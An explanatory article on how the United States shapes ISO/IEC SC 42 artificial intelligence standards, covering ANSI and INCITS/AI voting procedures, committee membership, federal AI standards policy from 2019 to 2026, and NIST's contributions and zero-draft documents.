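# ISO/IEC JTC 1 AI standards in United States policy: NIST, INCITS/AI and federal strategy

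## How the United States forms a position on JTC 1's AI standards

ISO/IEC JTC 1 is the joint committee through which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards for information technology. Its subcommittee SC 42 writes those on artificial intelligence. The United States takes part through private organisations. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) holds the national membership, and a committee called INCITS/AI decides how the country comments and votes on each draft. The committee's members include companies, universities, individuals and federal agencies. Presidents since 2019 have told agencies to engage in AI standards work, but agencies are a minority on INCITS/AI and cannot decide the outcome alone.

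A standard is a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common use. Participants agree its text by consensus, and a recognised body approves it. Specialists call it a "documentary standard" to distinguish it from a physical measurement standard, such as a reference weight. Most documentary standards are voluntary and become binding only if a law, a contract or a buyer requires them. SC 42's documents include a vocabulary of AI terms, methods for testing the robustness of neural networks, and requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems.

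### SC 42 and the path of a draft

JTC 1 created SC 42 at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok in October 2017, and the subcommittee first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its mandate is to write general AI standards and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI in their own fields, such as medical equipment or railways (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). By September 2024 it had published 32 documents and had 44 projects under way and more than 800 experts involved, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) reports more than 50 participating national bodies.

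Americans hold the two central posts in SC 42. ISO lists ANSI as the secretariat, which provides administrative services, and Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027. Diab has chaired the subcommittee since its creation and works for Futurewei Technologies, a US subsidiary of the Chinese company Huawei. Neither post carries the US vote. Under the rules of INCITS, the organisation that runs the US committees, an American who chairs an international committee may not also lead or speak for the US delegation to it. Leadership of the working groups, where most of the drafting happens, is spread more evenly across countries. In November 2024 their five convenors came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China.

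A project starts with a new work item proposal. Under the directives that govern ISO and IEC committees, two-thirds of the participating members that vote must support it, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five must promise to supply experts. A working group then writes working drafts. When the text is mature enough, the subcommittee circulates a committee draft for national comments and votes, sometimes more than once. The draft international standard comes next, and it passes if two-thirds of the participating members voting approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. A final draft may follow, with a yes-or-no vote under the same thresholds, before the standard is published. Each country has one vote, regardless of its size or how many engineers it sends.

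### A private national membership

ANSI is the sole US member of ISO and, through its US National Committee, of the IEC. It leaves technical positions to Technical Advisory Groups, which its *International Procedures* describe. These are the US version of mirror committees, national committees that follow an international committee and settle their country's position on its work. The group for JTC 1 is the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), whose secretariat is provided by a trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council. INCITS's *JTC 1 and ISO Entities/U.S. Technical Advisory Groups* assigns SC 42 and all its working groups to INCITS/AI, which dates from 2018 and has been officially named INCITS/Artificial Intelligence since January 2022.

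Other countries give the state a larger role. In China, a government agency, the Standardization Administration, holds the ISO membership, and the state sets priorities for standards in national plans. Japan's member is a council attached to the industry ministry. Britain and Germany are closer to the American model, with private national bodies that have formal agreements with their governments. The U.S. government has notably little formal power over the vote, since INCITS's rules give no federal agency a veto or any right to instruct the committee.

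### Why federal agencies take part

Two rules bring agencies into this private system. The first is the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which became law in March 1996. It requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies in their policies and activities. They must also help write such standards when this serves the public interest and fits their mission, priorities and budget. That last condition gives agencies wide discretion, since one short of staff or money can legally decline to take part.

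An agency must use consensus standards unless doing so would conflict with other law or be "otherwise impractical". If an agency does not use them, its head must explain the choice to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies.

The second rule, OMB Circular A-119, was last revised in January 2016 and adds detail to the first. It describes a voluntary consensus process as one with openness, a balance of interests, due process, a means of appeal and general agreement short of unanimity. It defines "impractical" broadly to cover a standard that is inadequate for the agency's programme, infeasible to use, or more burdensome than an alternative. Agencies keep their authority to decide what to regulate and how strictly. Under the Circular, federal staff may join standards committees as equals and vote, but should avoid dominating the proceedings. An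 official's participation does not commit the agency to adopt the resulting standard.

So the law favours AI standards like SC 42's over those an agency writes for itself, but it does not require any agency to adopt a particular SC 42 document.

### One ballot, step by step

INCITS (2021) describes how the US forms its position. INCITS later released a revised draft of these procedures, with comments due by 2 January 2026, so details may have changed. Suppose SC 42 circulates a committee draft on human oversight of AI systems.

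ANSI receives the draft for the United States, and the INCITS secretariat passes it to INCITS/AI. Members submit comments, which usually propose specific wording changes. The committee must also consider comments from other US mirror committees, such as the one on cybersecurity, and make a concerted effort to settle differences. It then votes at a meeting or in a 14-day ballot by correspondence. A member that votes no by correspondence must give reasons and, if possible, name the change that would change its vote to yes.

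A US position needs yes votes from two-thirds of the members voting yes or no and from a majority of all voting members. In a committee of 30 voting members where 20 vote yes or no, 14 yes votes would meet the two-thirds test but fall short of the 16 needed for a majority. Abstentions and unreturned votes therefore count against a position in the majority test. Once the committee agrees, INCITS forwards the vote and comments to ANSI, which submits them to SC 42. INCITS/AI may not send a US position to the subcommittee directly.

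At the later stages, the INCITS Executive Board makes the final decision instead of INCITS/AI. The Board, which is also the US mirror committee for JTC 1 as a whole, holds its own ballot on INCITS/AI's recommendation, again under the two-thirds rule.

| Stage | Who settles the US position |
|---|---|
| New work item proposal within SC 42 | INCITS/AI, unless the Executive Board objects |
| Committee draft | INCITS/AI |
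| Draft international standard | Executive Board, on INCITS/AI's recommendation |
| Final draft international standard | Executive Board; INCITS/AI's officers may resubmit the earlier position if it has not changed in substance |

After an international standard is published, INCITS by default adopts it unchanged as an American National Standard, provided the United States voted for it and it does not conflict with an existing national standard. INCITS/AI can argue against adoption, but its objection succeeds only if the Executive Board accepts its reasons.

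The formal vote comes late and is only one way to influence a standard. Experts attend SC 42's working groups as individuals, not as national delegates, so an American engineer can submit text as an "Individual Expert Contribution" without review by INCITS/AI. An organisation that can pay someone to sit in a working group for two years may therefore shape a draft well before the US committee votes on it. At SC 42's plenary meetings, however, every US delegate must support the agreed US position.

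### Who sits on INCITS/AI

Any "U.S. National Interested Party" that the work directly affects may join. The term covers U.S. citizens and permanent residents, government bodies (federal, state or local), and organisations domiciled in the United States. American branches of foreign companies qualify, and Futurewei, Hitachi Vantara and Nokia of America participate on that basis.

Each organisation has one vote, regardless of size. Each federal agency also has one, except the Department of Defense, which may have up to four through separate entities such as the Army and the Navy. A newcomer attends its first meeting without a vote and gains one by paying the fee, signing the membership agreement and attending one of the next two meetings. A member that misses two of three successive meetings gets a warning. If it also misses the next one, it drops to advisory status, with access to documents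 but no vote. The same applies to unreturned ballots. INCITS/AI was meeting online every month when INCITS advertised for members around November 2020.

INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page, in a copy archived in April 2024, lists 42 participants. Five are federal:

- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that coordinates federal work on standards
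- the National Security Agency, listed under the Department of Defense
- the Department of Homeland Security
- the Department of State
- the Food and Drug Administration

The list does not separate voting from advisory members. Even if all five vote, they fall well short of the third needed to block a position when all members take part. Most of the others are companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. The list also includes two universities and one non-profit concerned with extreme risks, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

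The officers also come from industry. INCITS's *AI* page, archived in November 2025, lists Rohit Israni of CertientAI as chair, Lenora Zimmerman of Google as vice chair, Michael Thieme of Accenture as secretary and John Calhoon of Microsoft as international representative. Google is not on the 2024 list, so the membership has evidently changed since then. The Executive Board has a chair from Microsoft and a vice chair from Amazon Web Services, according to INCITS's *EB* page.

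Members pay an annual fee for each committee they join, and the Executive Board has a separate fee. An organisation can request a waiver, which the president of the Information Technology Industry Council decides on confidentially. Federal agencies also pay for membership. NIST's *International Committee for Informational Technology Standards (INCITS) Membership* notice, dated 17 June 2026, announced a plan to buy membership for December 2026 to November 2027. The package includes the Executive Board, INCITS/AI and eight other technical committees. The notice gives no price, but HigherGov, a procurement-tracking site that reposted it, added an automated estimate of $25,000 to $90,000 for the whole package, which is at best a rough guide.

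One item in that package, "Steering Committee SC 42", is separate from a seat on INCITS/AI. When the United States takes on the secretariat of a new international committee, INCITS asks at least three of its members to cover the cost for the first three years. Those members form a steering committee and have one vote each, however much they contribute. The 2021 rules let them nominate the American candidate for international chair, subject to Executive Board approval. The board may later move the cost into the general INCITS budget and dissolve the steering committee. NIST's purchase suggests that the board has not done this for SC 42, and that NIST, a federal agency, is helping to pay for the secretariat.

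### Working alongside restricted companies

On international committees, American engineers meet staff of companies that the US government restricts. The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations, mostly foreign, that exporters need a licence to supply with specified US goods, software or technology. Explaining unpublished technology in a meeting can count as an export. After the department listed Huawei in May 2019, some US companies held back from standards work involving Huawei because they feared breaking the rules. As a result, Huawei's engineers faced less American competition in committees where the US government wanted influence.

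In June 2020 the department allowed companies to share certain technology with Huawei and its listed affiliates for standards work without a licence. An interim rule of September 2022 extended the permission to cover software and every organisation on the Entity List. This matters for SC 42 because several Chinese AI developers, including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, have been on the list since October 2019. The permission covers items under the lightest export controls and some encryption technology, and applies only where participants intend to publish the resulting standard. Sensitive technology, such as the design of advanced chips, still needs a licence. The department revised the provisions again in July 2024, so the 2022 text is no longer current.

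### The argument over private leadership

Critics argue that this arrangement favours large firms. The fee is probably a smaller obstacle than the time required. Monthly meetings, ballots and working group sessions across time zones take up a good part of an expert's job, and a company that sells AI systems can justify that salary more easily than a charity or small business can. The 2024 list is consistent with this criticism, since it includes no trade union and no recognisable consumer group. Consumers and workers have some representation through Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation, which are official liaisons to SC 42. Liaisons can read and comment on drafts but cannot vote.

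INCITS has a rule on balance, but it is weak. ANSI's accreditation requires that no single interest dominate the body that approves standards, and the usual test is that no category of member forms a majority. In INCITS that body is the Executive Board, not INCITS/AI. The categories divide technology producers into hardware, software and general, so producers could hold most of the seats without any one category having a majority. Nobody tests for dominance on the Executive Board unless an affected party complains in writing.

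Defenders reply that the people who build and sell AI systems know what can be measured and what a company can put into practice, and that firms are more likely to use a standard they helped to write. NIST argues in its purchase notice that INCITS members work with developers and users before a product reaches the market, so the resulting standards win broad acceptance. NIST was justifying the purchase of a membership without competition, and it gives no figures to support the claim. The argument about uptake is still persuasive, because a voluntary standard achieves nothing if industry ignores it. The one-vote rule also stops a large company from outvoting small ones. The critics have a stronger case about drafting, where hours of expert time matter more than votes.

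Outsiders cannot look up how the United States voted on an SC 42 draft, which companies' comments went into the US position, or whether NIST was on the winning side. INCITS publishes its committees' structure, work programmes, member organisations, and meeting notices and agendas. Only members can see minutes, ballots, comments and INCITS/AI's 2024 annual report. A committee can open more of its records by a two-thirds vote, but not documents that set out international positions.

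## What federal policy has asked of agencies since 2019

Federal agencies take part in these closed ballots under public instructions, which presidents and NIST have issued since 2019 as executive orders, plans and strategies. The instructions tell agencies to do more AI standards work but let each agency choose where. They set few deadlines and come with little dedicated money. None requires an agency to adopt an SC 42 standard or vote for one.

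### The 2019 plan

On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI. Its aims included technical standards that reflect federal priorities for innovation and public trust, and international standards that promote those priorities. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, to write a plan for federal engagement. NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) followed in August.

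NIST named nine areas in which AI needed standards: terminology, data and knowledge, metrics, performance testing, networking, interaction between people and AI, risk management, safety, and trustworthiness. It found some standards already available in every area except trustworthiness, which covers qualities such as accuracy, explainability and security. A number of the available standards were written for older technologies.

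An agency could engage with a standards project at one of four levels:

- **Monitoring:** following a project or a wider programme of work
- **Participating:** commenting on important drafts and contributing to them, possibly as an observer
- **Influencing:** building relationships with the main players and working on them through expertise and informal discussion
- **Leading:** convening a group, editing a standard, acting as liaison between committees or sitting on a standards body's board

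In SC 42, an agency that only monitors might read drafts as an advisory member of INCITS/AI, while one that leads might supply the editor of a standard. NIST advised agencies to first identify how they would use AI, then look for existing standards, and help write new ones only where they found a gap. It also urged them to join early, when a committee decides a project's scope and who will run it.

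The plan ends by recommending that the government coordinate its standards work better, with a named coordinator and a promotion path for staff who specialise in standards. It also recommends funding research into how standards can address trustworthiness, expanding partnerships with the private sector, and working with like-minded countries.

NIST deliberately did not single out any standards body, because federal policy leaves that choice to each agency and new organisations were continually starting AI projects. The plan's appendix of AI standards nevertheless opens with SC 42, listing three published documents, all about big data, and ten in preparation. SC 42's work on AI terminology, bias and the robustness of neural networks was still in draft, so agencies would have had very little to use in 2019 even if NIST had wanted to direct them to SC 42's standards.

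### What agencies did with it

In a House committee report attached to the December 2020 spending law, Congress gave the Commerce Department 180 days to report on the plan's progress. NIST's *A Report to Congress* is dated 1 March 2022, about eight months after the deadline.

Coordination had made the most progress. A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across agencies, created the post of AI standards coordinator and chose Elham Tabassi of NIST to fill it. In April 2021, an AI Standards Coordination Working Group began work under an existing interagency committee that NIST chairs. Its tasks include coordinating government positions on draft standards, which could affect voting in INCITS/AI, where each agency otherwise casts its own vote.

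The coordinator's office sent agencies a questionnaire. Nearly all replied that AI was relevant to their work, but overall they described their direct participation in AI standards as minimal. Some saw value in doing more but lacked the resources. Several expected their needs to depend on their own operations, which made a common approach difficult, and agencies consistently said they needed support from senior leaders. NIST's report doesn't count the officials or committees involved, so it is unclear how much participation "minimal" meant. The finding is still credible, because agencies had little reason to understate their own compliance.

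The promotion path was also unfinished. NIST was working with the Office of Personnel Management on a job classification for AI specialists, and several agencies were still reviewing their options. The report details workshops, research grants and international partnerships but does not mention SC 42.

The most durable mandate came from Congress, since only Congress can repeal a statute, while a president can revoke an executive order. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 directed NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and to develop the voluntary risk framework that became the AI RMF. It also authorised NIST to engage strategically in developing voluntary consensus standards, including international ones.

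### The 2023 strategy and its roadmap

The Biden administration treated AI standards as part of a wider policy on advanced technology. The White House's *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023) covers eight technology areas, including AI and machine learning, semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum technology. It has four objectives and eight lines of effort.

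| Objective | Lines of effort |
|---|---|
| Investment | Fund research that standards can build on; support standards on risk, security and resilience |
| Participation | Remove barriers for companies; improve communication between government and the private sector; strengthen the representation of the United States and like-minded countries |
| Workforce | Educate and train people for standards work |
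| Integrity and inclusivity | Deepen cooperation with allies; help a wider range of countries and smaller firms take part |

The strategy is much blunter about China than the 2019 plan, which referred only to "some governments" that manage standards centrally. The White House accused China of using economic pressure to win support for its proposals and of steering work towards bodies where it has the most influence. In response, the White House sought to strengthen private leadership rather than replace it with state direction.

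That answer depends on American companies taking part. The White House acknowledged that many do not, because their technology is immature, they want to protect intellectual property, or they have more urgent uses for their engineers. It said the relaxed export-control rule of 2022 had removed one barrier, and it promised to look at visa delays for people attending standards meetings in the United States. It also wanted federal research grants to cover standards work where appropriate. A proposed Standards Center of Excellence, led by non-federal organisations, would train people and help small and medium-sized companies take part. These measures are sensible because they address the cost of expert time.

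In part of the strategy, the government promises to lead more in bodies where it is the official member, such as the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In JTC 1, however, ANSI holds the American seat, so the strategy supports work in SC 42 mostly indirectly, through research money, training and encouragement.

In July 2024, the White House published an implementation roadmap for its *U.S. Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies*. Six of the roadmap's 16 immediate actions consist largely of tracking programmes, participation or agreements that already exist. Under others, agencies are to identify opportunities or raise standards work in their annual budget requests. Under the roadmap, agencies should act only where this fits their missions, priorities and legal authority, and the longer-term actions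 also depend on their budgets.

The roadmap defines "pre-standardization" to include bringing people together to write "seed documents", which a standards body can then develop into formal standards. NIST's later zero drafts follow the same idea.

### Executive Order 14110 and the global engagement plan

Section 11(b) of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for a plan to advance AI standards internationally, guided by the AI RMF and the 2023 strategy. According to NIST, the plan could address terminology, data handling, the trustworthiness and verification of AI systems, and risk management.

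NIST published *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST AI 100-5) on 26 July 2024, after receiving 57 comments on a draft it had released that April. The plan's recommendations are for everyone in the United States with a stake in AI standards, and separate boxes list priority actions for the government.

The plan sorts topics into three tiers. NIST considered how widely people recognise the need for a standard, how much international involvement would help, how urgent the work is and whether the science is ready. It judged these factors qualitatively.

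| Tier | Topics |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology; methods for measuring and testing AI; the origins of digital content; risk management; security and privacy; transparency between developers and users; training data; incident response |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity | Resource consumption of AI models; checking conformity with standards; datasets for testing |
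| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Explainability and interpretability; how people and AI systems work together; performance of AI hardware |

The top tier's label, "ready", overstates the maturity of some topics, because NIST put a whole topic there if one part of it was mature. In the topic on the origins of digital content, for example, NIST thought that recording a file's history in its metadata might be ready for standardisation, but that watermarking and the detection of synthetic content needed further study. In the testing topic, it doubted that some protocols for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, could be standardised yet.

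The reason for this caution is that a standard written before the science is settled may be useless or even technically incoherent, while one that arrives late may describe technology no longer in use. NIST conceded that existing standards processes may struggle to keep up with AI. Its partial remedy was to publish guidelines and technical reports first, because committees can finish them faster and build standards on them later.

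### What the plan says about SC 42

NIST treated several SC 42 documents as foundations for the top tier, including ISO/IEC 22989 on terminology, ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management and ISO/IEC 42001 on requirements for an organisation's AI management system. NIST wanted the terminology extended to cover generative AI, fine-tuning and red-teaming, and noted that SC 42 had already begun an amendment.

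It was more critical of the subcommittee's work on measurement. In June 2024, only 3 of SC 42's 28 published projects and 4 of the 33 in progress focused on measurement, and none dealt with monitoring the effects of deployed AI systems on society. Most of the rest concerned concepts and governance.

This gap is serious because a management standard can require a hospital to assess the risks of a diagnostic system, but it cannot specify what error rate is acceptable or how to measure it. NIST argued that shared metrics have to come first because performance-based standards depend on them. By its own ranking, SC 42 had done little in one of the areas where the need was most urgent.

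NIST still preferred international standards to domestic or regional ones. Where possible, it wanted governments to take shared ideas to international committees instead of creating more frameworks of their own. Crosswalks, which are tables that match one framework to another, would help in the meantime, but NIST expected a single agreed standard to last longer and be more widely accepted. This preference favours SC 42 but does not give it exclusive status.

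The joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, and people from the United States sometimes have limited access to its work. The committee also adopts ISO/IEC standards, so an American engineer who improves a text in SC 42 may influence a European standard as well.

### Who was supposed to act

The 2024 plan was the first to assign specific standards tasks to named agencies in most of its priority actions. The 2019 plan had done so only for some recommendations. NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and the Food and Drug Administration were to assign resources to standards projects that fit their missions and encourage their experts to join. All three were on INCITS/AI's membership list that year. NIST was also to ask companies and civil society which projects mattered most to them, and agencies were to share their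 priorities through the working group set up in 2021.

The State Department and NIST would also work on standards projects with foreign governments and translate important documents. State and other agencies would use foreign assistance to train people in partner countries so that more of them could take part in standards bodies. The National Science Foundation and NIST would encourage federally funded researchers to join standards work.

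Naming agencies made it easier to ask which ones had failed to act. But the plan provided no staff or money, and NIST described the leads only as suggestions. An agency that had told the coordinator before 2022 that it could not afford to participate received no new funds from the plan in 2024.

A deadline might have compensated for some of this. The order required a report to the President on the priority actions taken, due within 180 days of the plan's publication, on 22 January 2025. The plan (Dunietz, Tabassi and colleagues, 2024) also promised an implementation plan covering the agencies' next 180 days.

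### Revocation and a second edition

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and two days before that deadline, which ended the duty to report. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for agencies to withdraw further guidance issued under Biden's order, as Briefing Papers' *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025) recounts.

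In i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), a letter of 10 March to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a group of organisations asked that NIST keep its role in AI while the administration considered changes to staff and programmes. They reminded him that NIST's AI work had begun in Trump's first term, which the 2019 plan supports.

In April 2025, Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) issued a new edition of *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, describing the changes since July 2024 as editorial. The new abstract no longer mentions Executive Order 14110 or promises an implementation plan, but it still describes the public consultation and credits the State Department and the US Agency for International Development. The new edition also keeps the keyword "diverse multistakeholder engagement".

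The plan's description understates how much its status has changed. In 2024 the plan carried out a presidential order. The 2025 edition is a Commerce Department document with no order behind it, so agencies have no obligation to follow it. Its influence now depends on its technical priorities and NIST's reputation for getting them right.

### Policy since mid-2025

In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up under President Biden, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with using national security to justify censorship and regulation. CAISI became industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems, and it works with other parts of NIST on guidelines and best practices. Although its name includes "Standards", its duties have more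 to do with evaluating models than with committee work in SC 42.

The White House set out its wider AI policy on 23 July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which followed from Executive Order 14179. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (House Science Committee, 2026). It contains more than 90 federal policy actions, several of which involve standards (ANSI, *White House Releases New AI Action Plan*, 2025).

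The third pillar directs the Departments of State and Commerce to use American standing in international diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for AI governance that promotes innovation, reflects American values and counters authoritarian influence. This covers SC 42 but does not single it out. As with earlier directives, State and Commerce cannot impose the resulting position on INCITS/AI.

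By February 2026, NIST's focus areas included making the United States pre-eminent in AI technical and governance standards (NIST, 2026). They still included testing and evaluation, and resources for managing the benefits and risks of AI. That month NIST also launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, for systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In a keynote for ANSI's 2026 Innovation Summit, Schlenoff noted that no consensus standards for such agents existed yet. Agents were already in wide use by then, so the timing problem NIST had described in 2019 and 2024 had become real.

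### Continuity and change

Federal policy on AI standards has hardly changed in practice across three administrations. Companies lead standards development, agencies take part, and NIST coordinates the agencies. The 2019 and 2024 plans both prefer standards that specify results over ones that prescribe methods, and both warn against standardising too early. NIST presented the later plan as an expansion of the earlier one. The same laws still apply, including the 1995 act on agencies' use of standards and NIST's 2021 mandate.

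The stated purpose has changed much more. In 2019 it was American leadership built on public trust. The 2024 plan added human rights and the needs of low- and middle-income countries, and called for participants from many more backgrounds. Since 2025 the emphasis has been on dominance and resisting regulation.

These differences only partly follow party lines. In a 2019 plan, Trump's first administration called for standards to identify and minimise bias, protect privacy and take account of human values. His second has made opposition to "woke" AI a national priority. An official who followed the 2019 advice on bias might now find that harder to defend to superiors.

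The change of purpose probably affects SC 42 most in its choice of projects. In June 2024 the subcommittee was working on unwanted bias in machine learning, societal and ethical concerns, and environmental sustainability. The 2024 plan gave agencies clear support for that work, and the 2026 policy gives them less. Work on terminology, testing and security fits both. Federal votes may have shifted accordingly, but the ballots are not public.

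## What NIST contributes to SC 42

Federal votes are secret, but NIST has published which SC 42 drafts its staff work on. In March 2026 it listed contributions to projects in eight of the subcommittee's working groups. It is also writing full drafts, called zero drafts, which it intends to offer to SC 42 through INCITS/AI. By the end of July 2026 it had not reported submitting any.

### The laboratory and CAISI

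Two parts of NIST deal with AI standards. The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), its computing research arm, handles the committee work, coordinates other agencies, runs the zero drafts project and maintains the AI RMF. CAISI mainly evaluates models. According to NIST's March 2026 presentation *The International AI Standards Landscape*, CAISI's tasks include testing for cyber, chemical and biological risks and agreeing with developers on access to models before release.

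By November 2026 NIST had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Several NIST pages now use "super intelligence", or SI, where older ones used AI. The mission statement on the centre's NIST page includes working with other NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". The work NIST lists for the centre up to late November is mostly model evaluations and guidelines.

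### How federal views reach a committee

Agencies compare positions in the AI Standards Coordination Working Group, set up in 2021, before a draft comes to a vote. NIST's *ICSP Coordination Working Group for Super Intelligence (SI) Standards (CWGSIS) Charter*, updated on 18 November 2026, uses the group's new name. Each agency's standards executive approves its representatives, who share government positions on draft standards and proposed projects "where possible and practical" and work by consensus. NIST serves as secretariat. It also collects views from outside government, forms its own position and takes that position into the standards bodies.

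The charter gives the group no power to bind an agency, so two agencies that disagree can still vote against each other in INCITS/AI. The group is required to meet only three times a year, while an INCITS/AI ballot by correspondence can close after 14 days. Agencies therefore have to agree on many positions between meetings or go without a common position.

The group probably matters most to agencies outside INCITS/AI. In fiscal year 2023, NIST co-chaired it with the Department of Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation. The foundation was not on INCITS/AI's 2024 membership list, so the working group gave it an indirect route to the committee.

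### The projects on NIST's list

| SC 42 working group | Projects to which NIST contributes (March 2026) |
|---|---|
| WG 1, foundational standards | 22989, amendment on generative AI; 42102, describing AI methods and capabilities; 42003, guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001; 25870, data schema for incident reporting |
| WG 2, data | 42103, synthetic data |
| WG 3, trustworthiness | 25058, software quality for AI; 25570, reliability assessment; 25568, risks in generative AI |
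| WG 4, uses and applications | 25589, human–machine teaming |
| WG 5, computational approaches | 4213, performance metrics for tasks such as classification |
| JWG 2, joint group with the software testing subcommittee | 42119 series, testing of AI |
| JWG 5, natural language processing | 23281, overview of language tasks; 23282, metrics for them |
| JWG 6, conformity assessment | 42007, schemes for checking conformity |

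NIST also contributes to a standard on AI security, 27090, in a different JTC 1 subcommittee, SC 27. At least four of the 14 SC 42 entries concern measurement or testing, the area where NIST found the subcommittee's work thin in 2024. The list does not give the stage of each project or the size of NIST's contribution, which could range from a few comments to whole clauses. It identifies only one NIST editor, for ISO/IEC 25870.

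The amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 adds generative AI to SC 42's 2022 standard on concepts and terminology. Other standards use its definitions, and a definition can determine how much work a company has to do. For example, NIST's draft on documentation takes its definition of "AI model" from ISO/IEC 22989 but adds a note limiting the term to the model's architecture and parameters. A separate filter that blocks harmful answers is therefore not part of the model, so a company can document the model fully without describing the filter.

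ISO/IEC 25870 is a data schema for reporting AI incidents. It sets out which fields a report contains and in what form, so that a hospital and a software company can send reports to the same database. The editor maintains the text and enters the changes that the working group agrees on. This role gives NIST influence over the wording but no right to overrule the group.

NIST has also been working on incidents outside SC 42. More than 400 people attended its workshop in May 2026, and the resulting report lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) describes ten voluntary practices that NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in October for incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI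 agents. NIST could draw on these US government documents as editor, but other countries have no obligation to follow them.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series applies software testing to AI, and two of its parts deal with red-teaming. Ordinary software tests usually compare an output with a known correct result, which is harder with a large model because its results often show a tendency rather than a definite pass or fail. NIST's *Outline* (2025) also notes that people in AI use the term "red-teaming" inconsistently and in ways that conflict with its use in other fields. The working group will have to agree on what red-teaming involves before it can specify how to do it well.

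### Why NIST writes zero drafts

NIST launched the zero drafts pilot in March 2025 in response to complaints that AI standards take too long and need expertise from many people who do not normally attend standards meetings. Fixing both problems together is hard because each added participant also has to agree. NIST therefore consults widely before the formal process begins, so that a committee starts with a nearly complete text.

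NIST set out the process in these steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which to choose and what they should cover.
2. It publishes an outline for each chosen topic.
3. After comments on the outline, it publishes a full draft.
4. It revises the draft through further rounds of comment.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

Anyone can comment by email, and outside organisations can host listening sessions. NIST also consults its AI consortium and the interagency working group, according to *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by the project's lead, Dunietz. The consortium has more than 280 members from industry, universities and non-profits. A small charity can use these routes to affect the text without paying the INCITS membership fee or attending years of meetings.

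NIST offered four topics in 2025:

- documentation of AI systems and data
- testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which NIST shortens to TEVV
- concepts and terms for the parts of AI systems and the people involved
- technical measures against the risks of synthetic content

NIST chose the first two after public comment and adjusted their scope to reduce overlap with existing standards projects. The others may return if NIST extends the pilot.

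### The testing outline

NIST published the testing outline in July 2025 and took comments until 12 September. It proposed a general framework and left specific methods to an appendix because it judged the field was changing too fast to standardise them.

Much of the outline distinguishes terms that people often use interchangeably. Evaluation is the broad category. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. Testing is one method of evaluation, with a strict and repeatable procedure. If a bank buys a chatbot, for example, the supplier verifies it against the written contract, and the bank validates it by checking whether it can handle questions from the bank's own customers. Scoring the chatbot on a fixed set of questions is a test, and the result could serve as evidence for either verification or validation.

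The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, welcomed the effort in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). Clearer terms would help buyers and auditors, but a framework without methods does little to fill the measurement gap that NIST had identified.

Progress since then is somewhat unclear. Schlenoff (2026), in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, listed a testing draft as one of two zero drafts already released for comment. But on 30 July 2026, NIST's project page still offered only an outline on testing, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) called the documentation text the pilot's first document. In August, NIST opened its own separate testing framework for comment, described in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

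### What the documentation draft asks for

The documentation draft is further along. NIST released an extended outline in September 2025 and the first full text in July 2026, and asked for comments by 16 September. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) covers information that organisations publish about datasets and models, including models they keep private.

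Most of the text is advice. Documentation should be accurate, current and easy for its audience to understand. Organisations should provide versions for both people and machines, leave out private and proprietary information, and start writing early in development. Managers should provide time and money and appoint "documentarians" to coordinate the work, although the experts who built the model have to supply the facts.

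Some of these aims conflict. Detailed evaluation results help a buyer decide whether a model is suitable, but they may also help an attacker. Amironesei and Dunietz let each organisation weigh these aims according to its own objectives. Firms of any size can therefore use the advice, but a company can also follow it while disclosing little.

The firm requirements are in two templates, one for datasets and one for models, which users can extend through add-ons called profiles. The word "shall" marks a requirement in the ISO sense, meaning that a company must meet it if it claims to conform, but making that claim is voluntary.

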